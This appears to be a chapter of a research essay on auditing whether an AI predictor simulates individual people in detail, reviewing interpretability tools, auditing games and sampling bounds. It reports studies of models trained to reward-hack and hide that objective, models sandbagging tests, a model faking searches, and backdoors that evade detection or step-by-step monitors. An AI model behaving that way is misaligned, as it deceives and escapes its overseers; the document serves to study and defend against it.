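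Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found something like simulated discussion in such reasoning. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. Another language model labelled the written reasoning. After adjustment for length, the share of answers in which DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher than for its ordinary counterpart, and the share in which it shifted perspective was 21 points higher. Both behaviours were common on graduate-level science problems and rare on simple logic problems. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct, properly formatted answers to arithmetic puzzles, and it still began to question itself and shift perspective.

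That is a clear case of training for accuracy producing more elaborate computation on harder queries. But most of the "perspectives" are lines such as an objection that a proposed word wasn't in the original sentence. They have no stable beliefs or aims outside the problem, and they don't model the people the query asks about. The auditors could reasonably expect a hard contract question to produce more reasoning than an easy one, but they would still have to check whether any of that reasoning modeled the chair.

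Strategic questions may need the most detail, because predicting one agent can require modeling that agent's model of another. The chair's vote may depend on whether the chair expects the treasurer to object, and the treasurer's decision to object may depend on how the treasurer expects the chair to vote. If the predictor models five members and each member's view of the other four, it must maintain 25 models. Adding what each member thinks the other four believe about their colleagues brings the total to 105.

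Prakash and colleagues, whose work on characters and their drinks showed how a model retrieves a belief, also studied a small case of this. They started with a story in which Bob couldn't see what Carla was doing, so the right answer to a question about what Bob thought was in Carla's container was "unknown". When they copied in activations from a version where Bob could see Carla, the model's answer changed to the drink. Their experiments suggest that the model labels the sentence about who can see whom, then uses the label to fetch information about the observed character when it needs to update the observer's beliefs. In the middle layers, they had to replace activations at both the labelled sentence and the question to change the answer, as this explanation predicts.

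So the model can use one character's situation to work out what another believes. But Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what information it retrieves, because their stories had only two characters. Bob also didn't have to predict Carla's reasoning in these stories, as the chair must predict the treasurer's.

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma, which is about how best to respond to another player. Detailed personal material didn't improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 from predicting the sample average for everyone. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to the ones that would earn the most money. Strategic questions are a strong reason for a predictor to simulate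 a person in more detail, but present models may not do this well even with a two-hour interview to work from.

### Predicting choices without following the chooser

A system can predict individual behaviour well without anyone knowing whether it models a person in detail. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Centaur. It is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each prompt contains the record of one participant's session, and Centaur predicts that participant's next choice.

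On people held out of training, Centaur's score was equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets. Binz and colleagues then ran it through whole sessions by feeding its own choices back to it. In a task that distinguishes people who repeat whatever was rewarded from people who plan ahead, the same weights produced simulated players who did one, the other or a mix of both, as real participants do.

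How Centaur does this is less clear. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four experiments and removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models in all four. In two, it did so even when the prompt contained only the participant's previous choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, although it did best with the full prompt.

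A wider test supports a more favourable reading. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the prompt across 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders, performance fell below chance. Previous choices alone were not enough for the models to beat chance on average, so they must have been using the details of each task.

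Using the details still doesn't require a detailed agent model. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion on new participants in familiar experiments, and they say that such models don't specify a mechanism for how people choose. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like computation from human-like output. They got a comparable fit on one of Centaur's main tasks from other language models given only a description of how the task worked.

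*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur can predict people's next choices well and still play differently from them when it generates its own choices. In one task from its training data, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur's play didn't reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's average score and exploration on the same task were similar to people's, but those averages don't show whether it explores more when more choices remain. One plausible explanation for the mismatch is that a real participant's record keeps correcting Centaur's predictions, and Centaur loses that correction when it has to generate the record itself.

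No participant appears in more than one experiment, so these data cannot show whether Centaur has a model of a person that carries over from one situation to another. A harbour auditor would want to know whether a predictor has such a model of the chair, because a predictor that had learned only the rule about fares could not use it to predict a vote on dredging.

### Beliefs and characters inside the network

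Studies of activations give more direct evidence of what the system computes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small language models stories about people with false beliefs. The researchers could read both the protagonist's belief and the true state of the world from the activations, each separately. In the classic story where somebody moves Maxi's chocolate while Maxi is away, this would mean that the model represents both the cupboard where Maxi expects to find the chocolate and the cupboard where it is.

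Which of these a model uses depends on the question. *Mechanist* (2026), a study carried out with an AI system for investigating neural networks, compared questions about a fact with questions about the same fact after the prompt had given somebody a conflicting belief. It identified attention heads involved in the belief questions and tracked them through the training of a small model, Pythia-1B. During training, the effect of disabling these heads changed along with the model's ability to answer. The prompt and the wording of the question can therefore change which mechanisms the model uses, even when the fact stays the same.

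This machinery may be simple. Sahin and colleagues found that the heads that register a mismatch with the world work with a second group in later layers that retrieves the answer. A mismatch signal and a retrieval step might add one or two items to the count for Maxi, but a detailed model of the chair needs at least twelve.

The character that a chatbot plays also changes with the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three language models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged each model's activations over up to 1,200 answers per character. Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. The main dimension ran from the model's usual helpful assistant to figures such as bards and ghosts. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reports that coding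 conversations kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI gradually moved them away from it.

The method partly guarantees that an agent model made of nineteen numbers will look coarse, because averaging over hundreds of answers removes whatever a character believed or inferred in any one of them. On ordinary chats, the character dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and a particular belief about clause 14 would probably be in the rest. These characters are also roles that the model plays, whereas the board members are people it predicts. An auditor could use the dimensions to notice that a conversation has moved the model into an unusual role, but a normal reading would be little evidence of how closely the model was tracking the chair.

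None of these experiments measured anything like D(q). Together they are good evidence that what a model represents about people depends on the query, but none shows that a current system passes a demanding threshold. The characters in the belief experiments have one or two beliefs each, and the studies of larger simulations measured accuracy without examining the computation behind it.

### Whether a good world model needs to simulate anyone

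The AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis thinks a well-built world model could often avoid simulating people. Ruthenis's plan for building one, *Research Agenda*, begins with how people cope with complexity. To predict what will happen to a company, they consider the state of the economy and then work out its effect on that company, ignoring all other companies. They can then narrow the prediction to one acquaintance who works there. This works because the parts of a system are roughly independent once you know its overall state. The first ferry calculation likewise treated residents as roughly independent once the passenger rate was known.

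In a discussion of the agenda, Ruthenis compared good abstraction to calculating sin(x). The function equals an infinite series, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, but someone who recognises the series can use the sine function without adding up the terms. Similarly, a world model might predict the outcome of a long process involving people without simulating it. Ruthenis expects this to work for "a large class of situations".

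*Weeping agents* objects that a model compresses the data by representing agents. Human decisions explain so much of what we observe that the shortest description of the world will include the people making them. It argues that removing or isolating the agents would make the model extremely unreliable. Restricting the model to physics or biology might not help much, because agents arise in those systems too, and people's choices affect which observations enter the data.

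The critic is surely right that the shortest good account of ten years of the harbour board's minutes would mention five people with aims. This shows that a world model needs a general understanding of agents, but not that it must simulate one whenever it answers a question. A passenger rate, for example, is a much shorter summary of ferry traffic than a biography of every passenger. When a question concerns one person, Ruthenis's method avoids modelling everybody else, but it still has to model that person well enough to answer. If the question is how the chair will vote on an unfamiliar draft, narrowing down to the relevant component still means modelling the chair.

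The disagreement is about how often a shortcut like the sine function exists for human decisions. One exists if the chair rejects every fare rise. Game theory also offers shortcuts, because an analyst can sometimes calculate an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own choice, without following each player's thoughts about the others. But real people don't reliably make equilibrium choices. Oh and Gobet cite a study of 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games in which people's strategic sophistication varied with context more than theories with fixed parameters allow. In Park and colleagues' games, the simulated players' choices were also too close to the one that would earn the most. Where a shortcut mispredicts what people do, a predictor trained for accuracy could still improve by simulating them in more detail.

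Ruthenis also suggests leaving agents out of the training data, at least for tasks such as medical research or mathematics, and hopes that a precise definition of an agent might one day let designers exclude agents from a world model altogether. A predictor trained without any data about people would give the city no useful information about its board. Excluding only detailed agents would leave the city with the coarse forecast, which would be adequate for routine contracts but would give a probability of one half for every vote in which all five members are toss-ups.

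## What inspecting the weights can and cannot show

An auditor who reports that there is no detailed agent "in the weights" could mean that the weights store no copy of a particular person, such as the former mayor whose speeches were in the training data. The auditor could also mean that the weights contain no machinery able to build a detailed model from the information in a query, or that the predictor doesn't build one for any query.

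A program can run something that its own code doesn't contain. Searching the code of a Python interpreter, which runs programs written in Python, won't turn up a chess player, but the interpreter has the machinery to run one and will play chess when given a chess program. A pocket calculator lacks that machinery, so no input will make it play chess.

A predictor trained on text about people is much more like the interpreter. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied could already retrieve a character's belief from the prompt when a question required it, and a far larger predictor probably has similar machinery. The weights claim may well be true of the city's predictor, but that is very little evidence about what the predictor builds while answering a query.

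After training, the weights and the query together determine the whole computation, so D(q) has a definite value for every query q before anyone asks it. But nobody can find that value simply by looking at the weights and the query, just as nobody can find perfect play in Go simply by reading the rules.

The simplest way to find out is to run every query. If the city's web form accepts only one of twelve ferry routes and a date in the coming year, there are 4,380 possible queries, and the auditors can run them all. Free text allows too many queries for that. The small language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reads up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁷ different full-length inputs. To learn about more queries than they can run, auditors need to understand how the weights produce answers. Researchers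 mostly learn this by watching a network process data, and what they learn depends on the data.

### Feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a network's activations, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as fog or a day of the week. Researchers usually make one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few entries from the list. They label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

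Suppose the harbour auditors train a dictionary on activations from a million ferry questions. The dictionary won't learn an entry for "the chair expects the operator to walk away", because that entry would never help to rebuild any of those activations. When someone later asks the contract question, the dictionary will represent the chair's belief with its closest entries, or leave it in the part of the activation that it fails to rebuild.

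This can happen even when the data include a few examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on photographs of birds, very few of which had purple underparts. The dictionary didn't learn an entry for purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that feature showed it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) mentions earlier researchers who trained dictionaries on narrower material to recover rare concepts that dictionaries trained on broad material had missed. That is a good remedy for auditors who already know which subject to focus on.

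Auditors also have to choose which queries to use when reading a finished dictionary. In *AuditBench*, most of the tools that look inside a model ran on 50 generic prompts. None of these tools helped the AI investigator find one implanted behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everybody else normally. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did help. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and by following this up the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. If the city's predictor can generate text, the harbour auditors could likewise have it write queries to which it assigns high probability, and some of these might be about votes.

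Generic prompts are sometimes enough to uncover a model's hidden behaviour. Another group of models in *AuditBench* expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users raised specific legislation. On one of them, a feature dictionary returned entries about AI governance and criticism of governments, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But researchers had planted that behaviour with a narrow set of documents, which may make it easier to find than behaviour that ordinary training produces.

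### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden trait, and another group that doesn't know the trait tries to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model, and *AuditBench* reports that three of them found the objective.

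A follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, set AI agents the same task. It found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were the key to winning. The search tool may be more useful for the harbour auditors. If they found decades of board minutes in the training data, they would know that the predictor had a lot of training in predicting votes, which they could not learn from any number of questions about ferries.

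Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but they audited only one model with one objective, and later results are worse. The investigator in *AuditBench* could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, but averaged 22.2% on the hardest type of model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to spot models that deliberately underperformed in tests. They classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after they gained more access.

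Suppose the city thinks there is a 50% chance that its predictor has some hidden trait. If an audit catches 58% of such traits and never raises a false alarm, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 30%. If the audit caught 22%, a clean result would lower it only to about 44%.

A detailed model of the chair also differs from the hidden traits in these games, which belonged to the audited models themselves. The information about the chair may arrive with the query, and a query about another city's board would produce models of different people. An investigator with ten guesses about what a model is hiding is unlikely to guess something that the next user will supply.

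### Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition addresses the problem of data most directly, because it divides up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the method, and Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to apply it to a whole language model, the one with the 512-token limit. That model has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

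The researchers split each of the model's 24 main weight matrices into very simple matrices that each read one direction in the activations and write to another. These parts, plus a remainder, add up exactly to the original weights. A second network learns which parts matter for each input. A part doesn't matter if the researchers can remove some or all of it, along with any other parts that don't matter, without changing the model's output.

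The test requires "any" combination because a weaker test would be easy to cheat. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text. Such parts would reveal nothing about how the model works or what it would do with a new text. The stricter test excludes them because they would interfere with one another when switched on together.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but noticeably used only 9,972, and a token needed 205 on average. Many have a recognisable function. For instance, one pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

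The parts and the remainder account for all the weights, but which mechanisms get a part of their own depends on data. A mechanism that the model doesn't use on any of the texts will count as unimportant on all of them, and it can end up in the remainder or in a part that nobody has a reason to examine. Vigouroux and Sharkey rely on this in a version of the method that takes less compute, which picks out only what a model uses on a chosen set of texts and leaves everything else in the remainder. Auditors can measure the size of the remainder without running any queries, whereas a feature dictionary's errors appear only on queries that somebody runs. However, even a small remainder might matter a great deal on some queries.

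The label "unimportant" is also fragile. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. The output's divergence from the original, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40 after 320 steps. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can exploit random noise in circuits that the model isn't really using, but they expect to improve substantially on these results.

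Even a perfect inventory of parts would not solve the problem of the interpreter for the auditors, because the parts are more like the instructions an interpreter can carry out than the programs it runs. A larger predictor might model the chair through thousands of uses of small parts that also help it with timetables and football reports, and none of these parts would look like a person. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have traced how the parts work together for only a few behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". They call these accounts incomplete because the accounts leave out how the parts interact in the network's non-linear steps.

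The method may be more useful for removing abilities than for showing that they are absent. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the 1,638 parts that the same small model uses for CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. A model made only from those parts behaved much like the original on CSS, but its output collapsed on every other language they tried, and on English it tended to output the word "the". The city could try to extract a ferry-only predictor in the same way. The auditors would still have to test it with contract questions, because answering some ferry questions, like the one about the fire, may use the same machinery for reasoning about people.

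### Proofs based on understanding a network

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such inputs, few enough to run all of them, and on average the networks answered 99.92% correctly.

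Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do it. A network attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next number down, and copies what it attends to. They used this to show that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, each with no more than three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that correspond to them. By checking only the simple ones, they proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times less computation than running every sequence. Their proofs that used even less computation guaranteed about 70% at best.

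In the terms used for the harbour, this is a share claim, with every input equally likely and ε = 0.047. The networks were actually wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand, but the proof allows about 790,000 wrong answers. It would be of little use to an auditor who needed to rule out a single contract question.

The gap grows because every network contains small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to cover the case where these combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices in a one-layer network with its main pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

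A proof also needs a formal statement of what it proves. "The output is the largest number" is easy to formalize, but "Fewer than twelve items on the agent's list affect the answer" would require a formal list for every agent that any query might involve.

Later work has improved the guarantees but is still limited to small networks, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes of both this approach and a related one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove that a mechanism found on one input persists throughout a neighbourhood of that input. Its method has reached four layers on a synthetic network, and its pruning demonstration used a network with 1,218 parameters. The method doesn't cover word substitutions, so a guarantee about one draft contract would not extend to the same draft with a different clause 14. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) includes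 a method that installs a readable program inside the network and uses a solver to check its behaviour throughout a declared set of inputs. The guarantee applies only to the modified network and only within that set.

Auditors could settle for an estimate instead of a proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate how often a simple network produces a given output without running it on any inputs. They start from a mathematical description of the input distribution and work out how each layer changes its average, its spread and finer features of its shape. In one experiment, their method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695, but their method was accurate to within 30% for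 events a hundred times rarer.

An auditor would want that ability for a share claim about very rare trigger queries. However, these networks had random weights, and their inputs were random numbers from a known distribution. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with inputs that no formula describes, such as real users' questions.

### A formal game about rare triggers

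Wu and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has also studied when anyone can detect a rare behaviour at all. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets this up as a game between an attacker and a defender, involving a class F of functions that output yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
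2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the function's full description. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one input, and nobody could tell which one had been altered.

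The main result depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, suppose each rule in a class rejects draft contracts with fare rises above some limit. Some of these rules approve a 3% rise and others reject it, so the class can produce both answers for a single draft. But no rule rejects a smaller rise and approves a larger one, such as 2% and 5%, so the VC dimension is 1. Classes with a higher VC dimension can fit more patterns and take more examples to learn.

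Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". So the defender can be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and otherwise has no such assurance.

The winning strategy is to train many replacement functions, each on a fresh sample of the suspect function's answers, and take a majority vote of their answers on the input being checked. When ε is small, most samples contain no input on which f and f* disagree, so most of the replacements resemble the original. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each replacement would learn from about 200,000 answers, and the proof limits the defender's chance of failure to about 1.5%. With an ε of one in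 a thousand, each could safely use only about 200 answers, and the proof no longer gives a guarantee.

This strategy can take an impractical amount of computation, but there is a much faster one for decision trees. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender only has to count the tests used on that input and raise the alarm if there are too many.

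To see why, suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have up to 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If f reaches its answer on the trigger after j questions and f* after k, the two trees disagree on at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs. That share can be at most ε, so j + k must be at least 40, and at least one of the trees must reach its answer after 20 or more questions. A random input gets that deep into a 1,000-leaf tree less than once in a thousand. The attacker chose f before the trigger was picked at random, so the deep leaf almost certainly belongs to f*.

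Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours planted in general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, provably cannot be detected in any realistic amount of time. This holds whether the defender examines the function beforehand or has the trigger.

The decision trees show how much easier it can be to check each input than to audit the function before use. A tree that nobody has tampered with may have a few leaves 20 questions deep, so finding one in advance doesn't show tampering. Such a leaf becomes suspicious when the current input leads to it, but a static audit has no current input. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that information about how the function was produced could also help. Detection might be feasible even in the worst case if the auditor has access to the whole training process.

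### Whether refinement behaves like a planted trigger

ARC designed the game to address a different concern, that an AI system might behave well in training and badly when it detects that it is outside training. On-demand refinement differs from both this behaviour and a planted trigger, mostly in ways that help the auditor.

The result for general circuits depends on an attacker who deliberately obscures the function. Nobody is deliberately hiding refinement, so the result is only weak evidence that refinement is hard to find. It is still some evidence because, as ARC points out, trained networks are largely obscure to the people who study them even though nobody set out to make them so.

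Refinement also serves a whole class of queries, whereas the trigger in the game can be a single input among trillions. In the city's case, one query in 10,000 concerned a draft contract. The machinery for answering such questions would have developed in training only if it often improved predictions, so it was probably active on much of the training data. Auditors can therefore partly address the problem of data-dependence by building their dictionary or decomposition from the training data, especially from texts about how people make decisions. This gives them a fair chance of finding the machinery that is never active on ferry questions.

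The defender's voting strategy, on the other hand, probably won't help them. ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so even for a network with 67 million parameters, the guarantee would need an ε far below one in 67 million. Contract questions are thousands of times more common than that. Rarer questions wouldn't help either, because the strategy relies on training replacements that haven't learned the planted behaviour. Refinement makes answers more accurate, so a replacement trained on the predictor's answers might well learn to refine too. ARC has a similar objection to using the strategy against deceptive systems, since training a new model could reproduce the original problem. A trigger in the game also has to change the answer, whereas a detailed model of the chair may give the same forecast as the board's approval rate.

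The decision-tree strategy is a better guide because it checks how the function reached its answer. For a predictor, the equivalent would be checking the computation behind each query. But Christiano and colleagues include an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from the original on just one input. Even on that input, every step in the formula receives combinations of values that are common on random inputs, so a defender who checked the steps one at a time would see nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the rare part.

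A model of the chair could escape notice in the same way. A predictor may take steps such as "this person hasn't read that document" and "this person wants that outcome" in thousands of ordinary queries. A monitor that looked for unusual steps might flag none of them, even when fourteen together describe the same person and take D(q) past the threshold.

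## What a clean sample of queries shows

The auditors can't learn D(q) for most queries by reading the weights, but they can measure it by running a sample. Suppose they draw 10,000 queries at random from the city's logs, run them all, check every flag from their detector with the slower test, and find that no query reaches the threshold. This result supports a share claim, and the sample size determines how small the claim's limit ε can be.

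### The bound from zero findings

Let p be the true trigger rate, meaning the probability that a query from the test distribution is a trigger query. The chance that n independent queries are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high enough to push this chance below 5%, a clean sample would be surprising, so the auditors reject all such rates. The highest rate they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

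p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. With 10,000 clean queries, the trigger rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If the city's service has grown to a million queries a day, that rate would mean 300 trigger queries a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. It isn't the probability that this predictor's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the auditors knew beforehand. If contract questions are the only trigger queries and make up one query in 10,000, as before, 37% of samples of 10,000 will contain none of them, even though the predictor builds a detailed model of somebody 100 times a day.

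An imperfect detector weakens the limit. If it catches a share s of trigger queries, the limit applies only to the rate of detectable ones, so the auditors must divide it by s to cover all trigger queries. If s is 80%, the limit rises to about 375 a day. The 80% estimate comes from a test in which the detector flagged 16 of 20 planted cases, but a detector that catches only 60% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Cautious auditors would therefore use 60%, which gives a limit of 500 a day, and claim 90% confidence in the result, because either of the two estimates could be wrong.

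| Clean queries | Highest trigger rate | Trigger queries a day, perfect detector | Trigger queries a day, 80% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 375 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 37 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 1.2 |

Even with a perfect detector, the auditors would need 3 million clean queries, or three days of the city's entire traffic, to show that the expected number of trigger queries is below one a day. An average of one a day still leaves a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. To show that this chance is no more than 5%, the auditors would need about 58 million clean queries.

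All of this assumes the queries are independent. If the 10,000 queries came from 200 users who each asked 50 versions of the same question, the sample might provide little more evidence than 200 independent queries, and the limit would be closer to 1.5% than 0.03%.

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) published a bound of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They have a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model, to predict how the new model will behave after release. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they also searched about 700,000 of its conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They found none, and concluded that no new kind occurred at a rate of 0.00286% or more.

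The 3/n rule would have given 0.00043%, nearly seven times lower. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, any of which might by chance appear too rarely to be detected. They describe the evidence for the audit's sensitivity as limited, since it comes from one fairly common behaviour, in which an earlier model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The harbour auditors should make a similar allowance if they would need several examples to recognise a detailed agent.

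### When use differs from testing

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the auditors drew their sample. Call it P, and let P′ be the distribution in use. Suppose no trigger query is more than κ times as likely in use as it was in testing. Adding up the probabilities of all the trigger queries gives

trigger rate in use = Σ P′(q) ≤ κ × Σ P(q) ≤ 3κ/n.

For example, contract questions might make up one query in 10,000 when the auditors take their sample. Then the board considers closing a popular ferry terminal, residents start pasting in the draft, and the share rises to one in 200, so κ is 50. The limit rises from 0.03% to 1.5%, or 15,000 trigger queries a day, even though more than 99% of the traffic may look the same as before.

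If use includes queries that testing could never have drawn, no value of κ is large enough to give a bound. The city might add a button for uploading documents after the audit, and the auditors couldn't rule out that every upload is a trigger query. If they know from another source that uploads make up at most 2% of use, they can add 2% to the limit, but that addition alone allows 20,000 trigger queries a day. This gap is realistic. Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with file attachments because their system couldn't process them, and many users would supply a draft contract as an attachment.

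Taken literally, the condition fails for every new draft, because the auditors couldn't have sampled a text that didn't exist yet. They have to assume that new drafts cause refinement about as often as the old ones did. That assumption is reasonable for next month's routine contracts, but much less so for the first contract the board has negotiated with an AI system. A hostile user can deliberately choose trigger queries, and then κ has no useful limit. The same weakness affects any guarantee that holds only on average over a distribution, including LawZero's claim about its Predictor's accuracy.

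Some measurements of ordinary shifts are reassuring. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own users with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the change of users altered the measured rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. In their worst overall error, they predicted the calculator behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test system and the live one. The harbour auditors should therefore check their set-up as carefully as their queries. If the live predictor can look up board minutes and the test copy can't, the same contract question may have a lower D(q) in testing.

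These factors come from behaviours common enough to count in both samples, and they don't limit κ for a rare query. Williams and colleagues also warn against relying on the factors after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The choice of test distribution matters far more when testers invent their own queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built random prompts from the vocabulary of a helper model and measured how often the tested model replied with at least 20,000 tokens. One NVIDIA model did so on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own helper, but on only 0.93% when the helper was a small Qwen model. Both figures are correct, because each is the rate for a different distribution. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often such long replies occur in real use.

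### Testing more heavily where detail is likely

If the auditors sample queries in proportion to use, most of their tests go to questions like the thousand about ferries. They could instead stratify the sample by sorting queries into groups and testing some groups more heavily than others. The obvious group to favour is questions whose answers depend on how one person or a few people will reason, because a detailed model improves those forecasts most. Suppose these "decision questions" make up 1% of use.

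Stratifying makes trigger queries much easier to find. The auditors would need about 30,000 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of drawing at least one question about a draft contract. Among decision questions, one in 100 is about a draft contract, so about 300 are enough. If they test 5,000 decision questions and find 50 trigger queries, they can multiply that 1% rate by the group's 1% share of use to get the overall rate of one in 10,000.

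Suppose the auditors test 5,000 decision questions and 5,000 others, and find no trigger queries. The trigger rate in each group is then at most 0.06%. That allows up to 6 trigger queries a day among decision questions, but nearly 600 among the others, which is twice what an ordinary sample of 10,000 would allow. Stratifying lowers the overall limit only if the auditors assume that trigger queries are extremely rare among the other questions. If they assume there are none, they can use all 10,000 tests on decision questions and bring the limit down to 3 a day.

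That hundredfold improvement comes entirely from the assumption, which depends on how well the auditors sort the queries. A search for names and job titles would miss the earlier questions about dredging and the ferry fire, which name nobody. Sorting queries by the estimated gain from a detailed model would be better, but the auditors should still keep a large ordinary sample as a check.

Stratifying also helps without this assumption. With 5,000 clean tests in each group, the limit is about 600 trigger queries a day, whatever share of use each group has. If decision questions grow from 1% to 20% of use, κ is 20, and the limit from an ordinary sample rises from 300 to 6,000. For the stratified limit, the auditors only have to assume that the mix of questions within each group stays the same.

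Some evidence suggests that rare failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave language models school maths problems, varying the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method tests a batch of versions, shifts the sampling towards values that led to failures, and repeats. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision on one problem. It needed almost as many runs as ordinary sampling on another, where the model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were scattered.

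The method also depends on finding some failures. A clean batch leaves the sampling unchanged, so the method would not guide auditors who have found no trigger queries. They would have to rely on a theory of where detail is likely, or on a score that rises before a query reaches the threshold.

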